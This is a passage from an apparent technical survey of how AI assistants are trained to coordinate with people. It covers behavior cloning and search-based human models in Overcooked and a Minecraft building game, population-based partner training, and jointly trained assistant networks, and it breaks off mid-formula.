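A clone with a low cross entropy can still play badly because its mistakes compound. A small error puts it in a situation slightly different from those in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. On average, it spends about 5 steps off course in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of steps off course. *Toward the Fundamental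 Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) derives that, in the worst case, this kind of error grows with the square of the task's length.

The gap between clone and expert doesn't always grow with the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studied clones trained to minimize the same loss as above, with rewards scaled so that longer tasks weren't worth more in total. The gap didn't grow in its two test environments. Still, a clone trained on a few recordings will often meet situations that the recordings don't cover. Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

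### Training with a copied partner in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues provided early evidence that even a crude clone of a human is a useful training partner. They suspected that self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, works well in games like Go because the players are opponents. An agent that expects perfect play benefits when an opponent makes a mistake, but it shares the loss when a partner in a cooperative game does. In one of their examples, an agent makes a move that would earn the pair 8 points if its partner also chose well, but she chooses badly and they get 1.

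To build the clones, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing each of the five Overcooked layouts. After discarding very weak games, including those that scored less than one person could achieve alone, they had between 12 and 17 recordings per layout. They split these in half and trained a clone on each half. One clone was the training partner for an assistant trained with PPO, and the other stood in for the human in simulated tests. The clones' input was 64 hand-picked facts about the kitchen, such as the distance to the nearest onion, because there was too little data to learn from the full picture.

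In the simulated tests, agents trained by self-play did far worse with the clone than with copies of themselves. The assistant trained with a clone did much better than the self-play agents when paired with the clone. A clone used directly as the assistant usually performed somewhere between the two.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with one of three agents: the assistant trained with a clone, an agent trained by self-play, or one trained in a population of artificial partners. The clone-trained assistant scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some layouts, a person paired with it scored significantly higher than two people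 playing together.

The agents' behavior suggests why. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually went around the kitchen in only one direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained assistant could adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. In Asymmetric Advantages, a self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for soup there while the person filled the bottom one.

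The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guessed that this was because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the clone could not do. They also considered whether a clone helps simply because it behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the assistant practices in a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler and colleagues' later success with more varied starting situations makes it more plausible. Carroll and colleagues' experiment shows that training with a clone helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the clone's likeness to people.

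A planning agent in the same study showed a risk of relying too heavily on a human model. It performed well with an exact model of its partner, but when it used a clone trained on the other half of the recordings, it got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse than a planner that expected perfect play. This happened even though the two clones had learned from similar players.

### When a good prediction score hides a bad partner

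In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) found that a clone can be a worse training partner than no clone. They tried to build a single human model for about $10^{13}$ possible Overcooked layouts from one recorded game on each of only 20 layouts. They recorded a simulated person so that they could compare each model with the simulated person's actual behavior.

An ordinary clone delivered no soups on any of the five test layouts, though its cross entropy was almost the same as that of models that played well. The players in these recordings spend more than half their time waiting, partly because the game runs so fast. A clone that gives "wait" too much probability can therefore predict most actions correctly but still fail to deliver a soup.

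Yang and colleagues got a much better model by taking a network that had learned to play well through self-play and training it on the recordings. The network could already make soup, so it could use the data to learn how people differ from perfect players. An assistant trained with this model earned the highest reward on almost all the test layouts, though sometimes by a slim margin. An assistant trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a self-play agent.

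These results all come from simulated people, but they show that researchers should check both how well a human model predicts individual actions and how well it performs the task.

### Adding search to a clone

People plan, and a clone can only imitate the plans they make. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess programs that each clone players at a different level. The weakest Maia programs can play better than the people they copy, because averaging over many players removes their individual blunders. But the clone of strong players is clearly weaker than those players in most types of game, probably because strong players think further ahead.

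Jacob and colleagues combined the clone with planning. The general idea is to choose a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$u(\pi) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

Here $u(\pi)$ is the expected reward, and $\tau$ now stands for the cloned policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the new policy matches the clone. Raising $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the clone but gives less weight to reward. The name piKL originally referred to an algorithm that does this in games such as Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously. Laidlaw and colleagues also use it for the version based on Monte Carlo tree search, which makes a similar trade-off.

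The tree-search version works as follows:

1. The clone gives a probability to each action in the current situation.
2. The search simulates many possible futures. At each simulated step, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\, \tau(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

3. After each simulation, it updates its estimates of how good the actions are.
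4. The model finally chooses an action with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it.

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\tau(s,a)$ is the probability that the clone takes that action, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term is a bonus for actions that the clone considers likely, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ sets the size of the bonus, so it determines how much the search favors human-like actions relative to high-reward ones.

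For example, suppose the clone gives action X a probability of 0.9 and action Y a probability of 0.1. The search has tried each action four times and estimates a value of 0.3 for X and 0.8 for Y. With $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 1$, X scores 0.81 and Y scores 0.86, so the search tries Y, which has the higher estimated value. With $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}} = 30$, X scores 15.6 and Y scores 2.5, so the search tries X, the action that people usually take.

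In chess, a moderate amount of search made the clones better at predicting people. The clone of players rated around 1900 chose the same move as the person 53.2% of the time. Adding search raised this to 54.3% at the best setting, but lowered it to 52.4% when Jacob and colleagues gave reward too much weight. The improvement was smaller for weaker players, which fits the idea that they plan less. Search also made the clones much stronger players. At some settings, they beat the clone without search in more than 90% of games while also predicting people better.

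People also differ in how far they plan. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) models players of different skill in the cooperative card game Hanabi by drawing $\lambda$ from a range of values.

### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

Laidlaw and colleagues compared all three approaches in MBAG. They recorded 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The participants built alone in half the games, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the blueprint.

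Laidlaw and colleagues trained three clones on these recordings: one on the games people played alone, one on the games they played with a helper, and one on all 18. They added search to each clone to make three piKL models. The remaining two models used no human data. One learned to build with PPO and a bonus for varied actions, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. The other learned with AlphaZero, a tree-search algorithm. They did not include the Boltzmann policy distribution.

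The table gives each model's cross entropy on real people's actions and the share of a house the model builds alone in a given time.

| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper | Built after 3 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
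| Clone, games with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, games with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The two reward-based models build far too fast. After three minutes they have built about 80% of the house, while people have built a quarter. They also predict people's actions very poorly. The PPO model does worse than guessing uniformly at random among the game's more than 20,000 actions, which would give a cross entropy of about 10 (assuming natural logarithms). This is probably because people can lay the same blocks in many orders, and the model has settled on one. An assistant trained with such a partner gets little practice with the detours and pauses of real builders, and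 may mistake them for clues about the house.

The clones predict people much better. A cross entropy of 1.89 means that the probability given to the person's actual action has a geometric average of about 15%, which is good with so many actions to choose from. But they are too slow. After ten minutes, the best clone has built 41% of the house, about half as much as people have. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate. A slow partner can make an assistant look more useful than it is, because it leaves work that a real person would already have done.

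Adding search makes the model build almost as fast as people, but slightly worse at predicting their actions. The piKL model trained on all the games has built 75% after ten minutes, compared with 80% for people, and its cross entropy is 1.98. In chess, search also improved prediction. The difference may be due to the amount of data, since each Maia program learned from about 10 million games.

The match in speed is partly a result of tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ and chose 30 because it gave a good balance between prediction and human speed:

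| $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper | Built after 3 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 39% | 82% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 21% | 65% | 88% |

At a setting of 10, the model starts much faster than people and predicts them less accurately. At 50, it predicts them almost as accurately as the plain clone but builds too slowly. No setting was best on both measures, so the choice depends on how much each matters for training an assistant.

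A search with a limited number of simulations never tries some actions and gives them a probability of zero. If a person takes just one of those actions, the model's cross entropy is infinite. To correct this, Laidlaw and colleagues used an estimate of the probabilities the search would reach if it ran forever, which gives every action at least a small chance. They used the same corrected model to train the assistants.

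Memory also made the clones more accurate. Without a recurrent network, the cross entropy of the clone trained on all games rose from 1.89 to 2.13. Removing the person's previous action from its input raised it to 2.40. The formal definition of the human's policy does not include such memory, but a model with memory can infer whether the player is an expert or a beginner and adjust its predictions. It may also learn the player's habits during a game, as the Boltzmann policy distribution does. Memory had little effect on the clone's building speed. In ten minutes, the clone built 41% of a house with memory and 43% without it.

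### Testing each assistant with other partners

Prediction and speed only indirectly measure a model's value as a training partner. An assistant may learn to exploit quirks of the human model it trained with, and then be useless to any other partner. To check for this, Laidlaw and colleagues used AssistanceZero to train one assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight models for 100 games per pairing. They recorded how much of the house each pair completed and how many blocks the human model placed or broke.

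Most assistants reduced the human model's work without leaving the house less complete, even with partners they had not trained with. The assistants trained with piKL models did best on both measures, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model trained on all the games for their main experiments because it predicted well, worked at a human speed and produced an assistant that worked well with other partners.

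This test is better than checking an assistant only with its own training partner, because it can reveal that the assistant depends too much on one model. But it can't establish that the assistant will suit people in general, because the eight models aren't independent. Six of them learned from the same five people, and each piKL model contains one of the clones. An assistant could do well with all six and still fail with a person who builds differently, such as someone who puts up the roof before finishing the walls.

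### A builder who expects no help

Another limitation of the piKL models is that their search simulates futures in which the other player does nothing, so it doesn't account for the assistant's future help. The models still react to what the assistant has already done, because their input includes the current blocks. They move on if the assistant has finished a wall, and they can remove a block that the assistant has put in the wrong place.

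Adding search to the three clones made their predictions of real people worse, by roughly twice as much or more when those people had a helper. Search raised cross entropy by between 0.07 and 0.12 for people building alone, and by between 0.21 and 0.23 for people with a helper. The assumption that the helper does nothing is a likely explanation for the difference, although with so few recorded games there could be others.

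The assumption leaves out teaching. A person who expects help might lay one block of each material early on to show the assistant what she wants, but a model whose search assumes an idle partner assigns no value to doing so. Milli and Dragan (2019) offer some reassurance in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. They compared robots that assume people are teaching with robots that take people's actions literally, and proved that the literal assumption is more robust when the robot might be wrong about which kind of person it is working with. An assistant trained with a partner who doesn't teach may miss some hints, but it is less likely to mistake ordinary actions for hints.

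Their result doesn't cover the division of work. Someone who has seen the assistant finish one side of a roof may leave the other side to it and start on the windows. The piKL model's search still plans as if the model had to build the whole roof alone. Its clone may have learned some of this behavior from the nine games with a helper, but the assistant probably trains too little with a partner who deliberately leaves work for it.

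## Training with many artificial partners instead of human data

The most accurate human models learn from recordings of people, which someone has to collect again for every new task. The assistant can instead train with many different artificial partners, with the aim of working well with a person it has never met. Researchers call this aim zero-shot coordination. Nearly all the evidence on this approach comes from Overcooked, a cooking game in which both players know what they are trying to make.

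### How self-play creates private conventions

In the Coordination Ring layout, two cooks carry things around a central counter. They can both go clockwise or both go counterclockwise, but if they go in opposite directions, they block each other. Suppose a pair earns 1 point for matching directions and 0 otherwise. An agent that plays with a copy of itself and goes clockwise with probability $p$ earns on average

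$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.52 when $p$ is 0.6, and 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1. Training therefore strengthens whatever slight preference the network starts with, until the agent always goes the same way. An agent that starts from a different random network may learn to go the other way. Two such agents each play perfectly with copies of themselves but block each other when paired.

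An agent could work with any partner by first watching which way the partner goes and then going the same way. Self-play gives the agent no reason to learn this, because its copy always goes the way it expects. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) contrasts this with competitive games, where each player gains by finding weaknesses in the other and so keeps creating new situations. In a cooperative game, once two players share a convention, neither gains by trying a different one.

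Training many agents together only partly solves the problem. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained 32 agents in random pairs as a comparison. They did better than self-play agents, but training together still encourages agents to play alike, because each has to work with all the others.

### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues' own method, fictitious co-play (FCP), keeps the partners apart:

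1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting network.
2. Save copies of each agent during training. Keep the untrained network, the finished agent, and the copy that comes closest to half of the finished agent's reward.
3. Freeze these 96 partners so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

The new agent learns a best response to the whole population. If $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ are the partners, it looks for the policy $\pi_R$ that maximizes

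$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_k, \pi_R)$$

Partners trained from different starting networks follow different conventions, and their earlier copies serve as less skilled partners without extra training. Since the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. It has a memory, so it can infer during the game which kind of partner it has.

The weaker partners were essential. When paired with a model trained to imitate human players, the FCP agent delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when its training partners had all been fully trained. Starting from 32 self-play agents instead of 4 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but starting from 128 raised them only to 10.8.

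Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games across the five standard layouts and earned ten cents per soup. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from the jointly trained population, or an assistant trained with a clone of human players (p < 0.001 for each). After every two games, participants said which partner they preferred. They preferred FCP to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained assistant was barely significant (p = 0.047).

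One reason may be that people in this study spent little time moving. A self-play agent rarely trains with a partner that stands still, but some of the FCP agent's training partners stand still. The FCP agent also used both pots about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents mostly used one.

### Making the partners more different

FCP relies on chance to produce different conventions. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a reward for variety, called population entropy, which measures how spread out the action probabilities in a situation are after averaging them across partners. If two agents at a corner of the ring both always go up, the entropy is 0, but if one always goes up and the other always goes right, the average is 50–50 and the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

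The entropy is also 0.69 if both agents choose at random, so the bonus can reward noise as well as distinct conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that subtracts each agent's own randomness, which gives 0.69 for the agents with different habits and 0 for the random ones. By this measure, the paper's maximum-entropy population was only slightly more varied than its FCP population (0.34 versus 0.31, averaged over the five layouts). In Forced Coordination, the two most similar maximum-entropy partners differed by 0.005, so one of them added almost no variety.

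CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains each new partner to score well with itself but badly with the partners already in the population. The new partner could learn to recognize unfamiliar players and sabotage the game, so CoMeDi also rewards it for playing well from situations that arise with those players. The paper's analysis of human games found that people follow several conventions, so an agent needs to know more than the most common one.

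The partners in all these populations are still trained for the official score, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every FCP partner cooks it. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils it by adding an onion. The paper proposes adding partners trained with extra hidden rewards, such as a reward for handling tomatoes, to the population. This method comes closest to an assistance game, but the assistant is still trained for the official score, so it learns to work around the partner's preference for tomatoes without being rewarded for satisfying it.

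### Generating new partners

A population is a finite list, and people may play in ways that fall between its members. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, instead train a model that can produce new partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarizes the player's style as a list of 16 numbers, $z$. A decoder uses $z$ and the player's history $h_t$ to predict each action $a_t$. Training maximizes

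$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The sum rewards accurate predictions of the player's actions. The other term keeps the summaries $q(z \mid \tau)$ close to a standard normal distribution, so that a randomly drawn $z$ should also produce a sensible player. The assistant then trains with PPO, and a new $z$ for each game gives it a new partner.

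The recordings can come from people or from 100,000 games between artificial agents. Liang and colleagues also combine the two by training on a maximum-entropy population, adjusting the model with a few human recordings, and drawing values of $z$ near the average for people.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks choose between onion and tomato soup. The table gives the average scores.

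| Training partners | Human recordings? | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | No | 26 | 34 |
| Generative model of the FCP population | No | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | No | 57 | 27 |
| Generative model of the CoMeDi population | No | 72 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | No | 76 | 64 |
| Generative model of the maximum-entropy population | No | 81 | 88 |
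| Clone of people | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| Generative model of people | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| Generative model of the maximum-entropy population, adjusted to people | Yes | 91 | 93 |

A generative model improved on each artificial population, though the gain over the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = 0.64). Such a model can't make up for a strategy missing from the recordings. For example, the CoMeDi agents never discovered tomato soup, so the model that learned from them didn't either. Participants' ratings of how well the agents coordinated mostly followed the scores.

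Liang and colleagues write that the version adjusted to people beats the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%. In their table, the best of those methods scored 76 and 85, so the margins are 20% and 9%, and the smaller one isn't significant (p = 0.43). The standard errors also look too small for 80 people playing one game per agent when each soup is worth 20 points, so the differences may be less certain than most of the p-values suggest.

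### Varying the kitchen instead

Jha and colleagues kept self-play but varied the environment, a method they call cross-environment cooperation. Their program can generate up to about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens by moving the onions, dishes, pots and serving areas around the five standard floor plans. A single agent with a memory trains for 3 billion steps, playing with a copy of itself in a new kitchen each game. A habit such as walking to the third tile from the left is useless in most of these kitchens, so the agent has to learn more general behavior.

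They tested it with 80 people, half of them in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The agent had never seen either layout, but it scored significantly higher than an FCP agent trained on the layout being played. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method in which the partner sometimes acts at random and a separate network predicts its next move. But participants rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it had the fewest collisions with them. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gives way to people even when this lowers the score.

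Training in varied kitchens doesn't always prevent private conventions. Zhang and colleagues built a small game with two goal squares, in which two players earn a reward only while both stand on the same goal square. With new partners and new goal locations, the cross-environment agent scored about half as much as their own agent, which had trained with several partners as well as in varied environments.

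Jha and colleagues had also tried to vary both partners and kitchens by adding E3T's random partner to the generated kitchens. On the standard layouts, their assistant's score with unfamiliar agents fell from 131 to 28. Zhang and colleagues combined the two successfully by first training partners across many kitchens, then freezing them as in FCP. They also trained the assistant to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

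In a trial with 73 people on the same two layouts, Zhang and colleagues' agent scored significantly higher than FCP, maximum-entropy, CoMeDi and cross-environment agents, among others. Participants also rated it more adaptive and less frustrating. But the trial didn't include E3T, GAMMA or a clone-trained assistant, so it doesn't show which method is best overall.

### Conflicting results

Strouse and colleagues' trial suggested that human data was unnecessary, since FCP beat an assistant trained with a clone. Liang and colleagues found the opposite on both their layouts, where FCP scored 26 against 54 and 34 against 85. The results may differ partly because of how well each team implemented the rival method. Strouse and colleagues trained the clone for their assistant on half of five recordings per layout, while the standard dataset that Liang and colleagues used has 15 for Counter Circuit.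 Liang and colleagues built their FCP population from 8 self-play agents instead of 32, and trained the FCP agent for a tenth as long. The smaller population alone probably doesn't explain FCP's low scores, because in Strouse and colleagues' simulated tests, 8 agents still gave 9.1 deliveries, compared with 10.6 for 32.

It is also unclear how much variety helps. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trained agents with the most behaviorally diverse population they could create, and found that these agents coordinated worse with new partners. Agents coordinated better when the training population led them to learn an internal model of their partner. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their partners were less varied overall than the CoMeDi population but produced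 a better assistant.

Differences between populations can also disappear in human trials. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), 40 people each played 20 games with agents trained on three different populations, and the three agents scored about the same. Gessler and colleagues call the original Overcooked unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination because broader training removes most of the failures.

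Population-trained agents can still miss simple opportunities to help. In *PopGen* (2026), self-play, FCP and maximum-entropy agents concentrated on serving soup and did very little when their partner was already serving it. With a partner that only served, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while the paper's own agent added about five per game.

A little human data still seems to help. In Liang and colleagues' trial, adding human recordings to the generative model of the maximum-entropy population raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit. In the harder layout the score rose from 88 to 93, a gain little larger than the standard error of the difference. The recordings can also lower the score. In an earlier round of the study, adjusting the whole model to 11 recordings of the harder layout produced an assistant that scored only 34, while adjusting only the decoder produced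 one that scored 104.

### From coordination to assistance

Nobody appears to have tested a population-trained assistant in a game with many hidden goals. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that FCP needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't produce agents that infer people's preferences in general. In MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues trained each assistant with a single human model.

There is some reason to expect the method to work for assistants too. An agent that trains with many partners has to infer something hidden about each partner from its behavior, and an assistant has to infer the goal in the same way. Zhang and colleagues could tell from their agent's internal state whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, with increasing accuracy as the game went on. The agent also acted on this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it left a pot for a skilled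 partner to finish, but completed a soup itself if the partner was weak. However, Zhang and colleagues say that the agent had learned the partner's general level of skill, not its specific intentions. They also distinguished only three levels of skill, while an assistant may have to consider $10^{400}$ possible houses.

The harder problem is that the partner's actions become evidence. In Overcooked, an assistant that misjudges its partner wastes some time, but it still knows that the goal is soup. In an assistance game, it can end up working toward the wrong goal. Suppose a share $w_k$ of the training games uses partner $k$, whatever the goal. The best response to the population then acts on the belief

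$$P(\theta \mid h) \propto P(\theta) \sum_k w_k \prod_t \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

where $h$ is the history of states $s_t$ and partner actions $a_t$. The formula treats the artificial partners' habits as if they were facts about people.

In the earlier example, two goals are equally likely, and a person steps left with probability 0.8 if her goal is A and 0.3 if it is B. If the artificial partners learned to play together with an assistant that couldn't see the goal, they and the assistant would benefit from inventing a code, because they earn the same reward. For example, the partners might step left 95% of the time for A and 5% of the time for B. An assistant trained with them would then be 95% sure of A after a single left step, but with a real person it should be only 73% sure.

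Adding partners that use the opposite code doesn't fix this. If half the partners step left for goal A and the other half step left for goal B, the assistant's belief in each goal stays at 50% no matter how many left steps it sees, so it ignores a clue that would have been useful with a person. Methods that train partners to behave differently from one another could make this worse, because partners can easily differ by using different codes for the same goal.

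Partners that learn to complete the task alone gain nothing by inventing a code, but their actions can still reveal the goal in ways a person's would not. In Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison, the two builders made without human data produced the worst assistants. Each assistant trained with only one partner, so the result doesn't rule out that a varied population of such builders would work better, but it is the closest evidence available.

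FCP's weaker partners have a related problem. A beginner in Minecraft may build slowly and make mistakes, but most of her blocks still show what she is trying to build. An untrained network acts at random, so its actions give no information about the goal. An assistant that learned about unskilled partners from such networks might learn to treat a beginner's actions as equally uninformative.

### What the population would need to vary

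For this method to carry over to assistance games, each artificial partner would have to be able to pursue many goals, and the assistant's reward would have to depend on the partner's current goal. The designer would also need to choose the goal independently of the partner. If partners that build quickly always built stone houses, for example, the assistant would learn to infer from a partner's speed that the goal is a stone house.

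The partners would also need to pursue the same goal in different ways, for example by starting with different walls, taking detours, pausing or changing plans. Their skill should vary independently of how clearly their actions reveal their goal. The Boltzmann policy distribution, which gives each simulated person consistent habits without using human data, could be a starting point. Another approach is to build human limitations into the partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) does this with limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. These partners behave broadly like real players but don't reproduce all the differences between players, and the paper's planned trial with people hasn't taken place yet.

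How people react to the assistant also matters. Some would ignore it, some would leave it part of the work, and others would try to show it what they want. They would also differ in how soon they remove a wrong block. This timing is important evidence in MBAG because the assistant learns so much by trying things and seeing how the person responds. An assistant that has trained only with partners that fix every mistake immediately may interpret a person's delay as approval.

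GAMMA could in principle generate such partners, but its list of numbers $z$ would mix the goal with the player's style. Giving the decoder the goal as a separate input would let a designer vary the goal and the style separately. Human recordings could then show which styles are common, as they did in Overcooked.

Recordings would also help researchers check the assistant before a trial with people. Laidlaw and colleagues' 18 recorded games include the blueprints, so a researcher could replay them to a population-trained assistant that predicts the blueprint. If blocks to which it assigns a 70% probability are in the blueprint much less than 70% of the time, the assistant is overconfident in what it infers from people's actions.

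## Training the assistant end to end

Once there is a partner to practice with, the most direct way to train an assistant is to let a neural network choose the actions and adjust the network according to the reward. Nobody programs the network to estimate the goal, so if knowing the goal helps earn reward, the network has to learn to infer it. This works in small games with two goals, but it has so far mostly failed in MBAG, which has roughly $10^{400}$ possible houses.

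### How reward can teach inference

One way to train such an assistant is with Q-learning. A network estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the assistant takes the action with the highest estimate. In the earlier example with two goals, we used Bayes' rule to calculate that helping toward A after the person steps left is worth about 0.45 on average. Q-learning adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its estimates. The average reward is the estimate with the smallest squared error, so by averaging over many games the network also learns an estimate of about 0.45. It doesn't compute the probability that the person's goal is A.

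It can only do so if it still has some trace of the left step when it makes the estimate, because if the person has since stepped back, the current state looks the same whichever way she went first. Training changes how a recurrent network updates its memory. Updates that preserve the left step lead to better estimates, so training favors them, and the memory comes to hold information about the goal.

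The network's memory only has to differ between histories that call for different actions. It need not represent a belief about the goal separately, and might combine the goal with the partner's habits. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the network has considered several possible goals or learned a shortcut that works with its training partner.

### Two networks that learn together

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trains both players at once. One network, the principal, takes the human's place and sees which of two kinds of object to collect. The other, the assistant, sees the objects and the principal but not which kind to collect. They move for ten steps around a 5×5 grid containing ten objects. Collecting an object of the right kind gives both a reward of +1, and collecting one of the wrong kind gives both −1. The objects are abstract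 shapes in most of the experiments, and lemons and plums in the last one.

Each player has its own recurrent Q-network, whose memory starts from zero in every game. Training moves its estimate for the chosen action toward the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(o_{t+1}, a, m_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward, $o_{t+1}$ is what the player sees next, $m_{t+1}$ is its memory by then, and $Q$ is its own estimate of the reward still to come. The players don't see the rewards during a game, and they have no separate channel for messages. Woodward and colleagues hoped that limiting them to physical actions would produce behavior that people could understand.

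The table compares the assistant with one that knew the target, one without memory, and a principal trained to work alone. It gives the average reward per game on arrangements of objects that the players had not seen in training. In the version on the right, the pair loses 0.4 points each time the principal moves.

| Assistant | Joint reward, free moves | Earned by assistant | Joint reward, costly moves | Earned by assistant |
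|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the target | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Has a memory | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Has no memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| None | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |

The trained assistant adds 0.6 points when the principal can move without penalty, where even a perfectly informed assistant adds only 0.9. It adds 2.4 of a possible 2.8 points when the principal's moves are penalized, because the principal then makes just enough moves to reveal the target and leaves most of the collecting to the assistant.

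Memory helped the assistant in both versions. When moves carried no penalty, the assistant without memory moved 80% of the time but never collected anything. It earned some reward when moves were penalized, perhaps because the principal's position on the grid still gave a clue to where the principal had been heading.

### Showing, following and asking

In some games with costly moves, the assistant inferred the target from the principal staying still. This worked because the two networks were trained together, so the assistant had learned when the principal would have moved. If a person stopped to think, the assistant could easily mistake the pause for information about the target.

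In another experiment, Woodward and colleagues put the objects around the edge of the grid and let each player see only the neighboring cells. The assistant learned to follow the principal until it saw a move that revealed the target, and then to collect objects itself. It learned this because the information led to more reward later, even though following was not itself rewarded. The pair earned 4.7 points per game, 1.9 of them from the assistant.

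The most elaborate behavior appeared in a tiny L-shaped world with one object, which was either worth collecting or not. In half the games, the assistant knew which. Each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.1, so signaling the object's value was wasteful when the assistant already knew it. When the assistant didn't know, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and either took one more step toward it if it was worth collecting or stayed still if it wasn't. The assistant acted correctly on this signal.

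This exchange works as a question and an answer only between players that share the code. It also depended on timing, because in some games the assistant wandered into the principal's view later on, when it already knew that the object was bad, and the principal didn't respond. The world has only eight possible situations, and training and testing used the same eight, so the experiment shows that asking can emerge but not that it carries over to new situations.

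Some of the conventions were arbitrary. When the players could see only neighboring cells, a trained pair tended to start every game by moving in the same direction, but the direction differed between training runs. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a population of principals to prevent this. They also note that an assistant can learn only from the kinds of behavior that emerged in training. Their assistants still raised people's scores in a user study with the fruit version of the game.

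### Why two learners are unstable

Q-learning works best when the consequences of an action stay the same. When both players are learning, an action that worked earlier may fail later because the partner has changed. Each network also has to predict a reward that depends partly on its partner's actions, without information about those actions.

These problems became serious when Woodward and colleagues gave the players images of the fruit instead of a coded description of the grid. In most training runs, the joint reward collapsed to less than 0.1 before training ended. To make training more stable, they split the estimate for the pair into parts:

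$$Q \approx V + A^P + A^A$$

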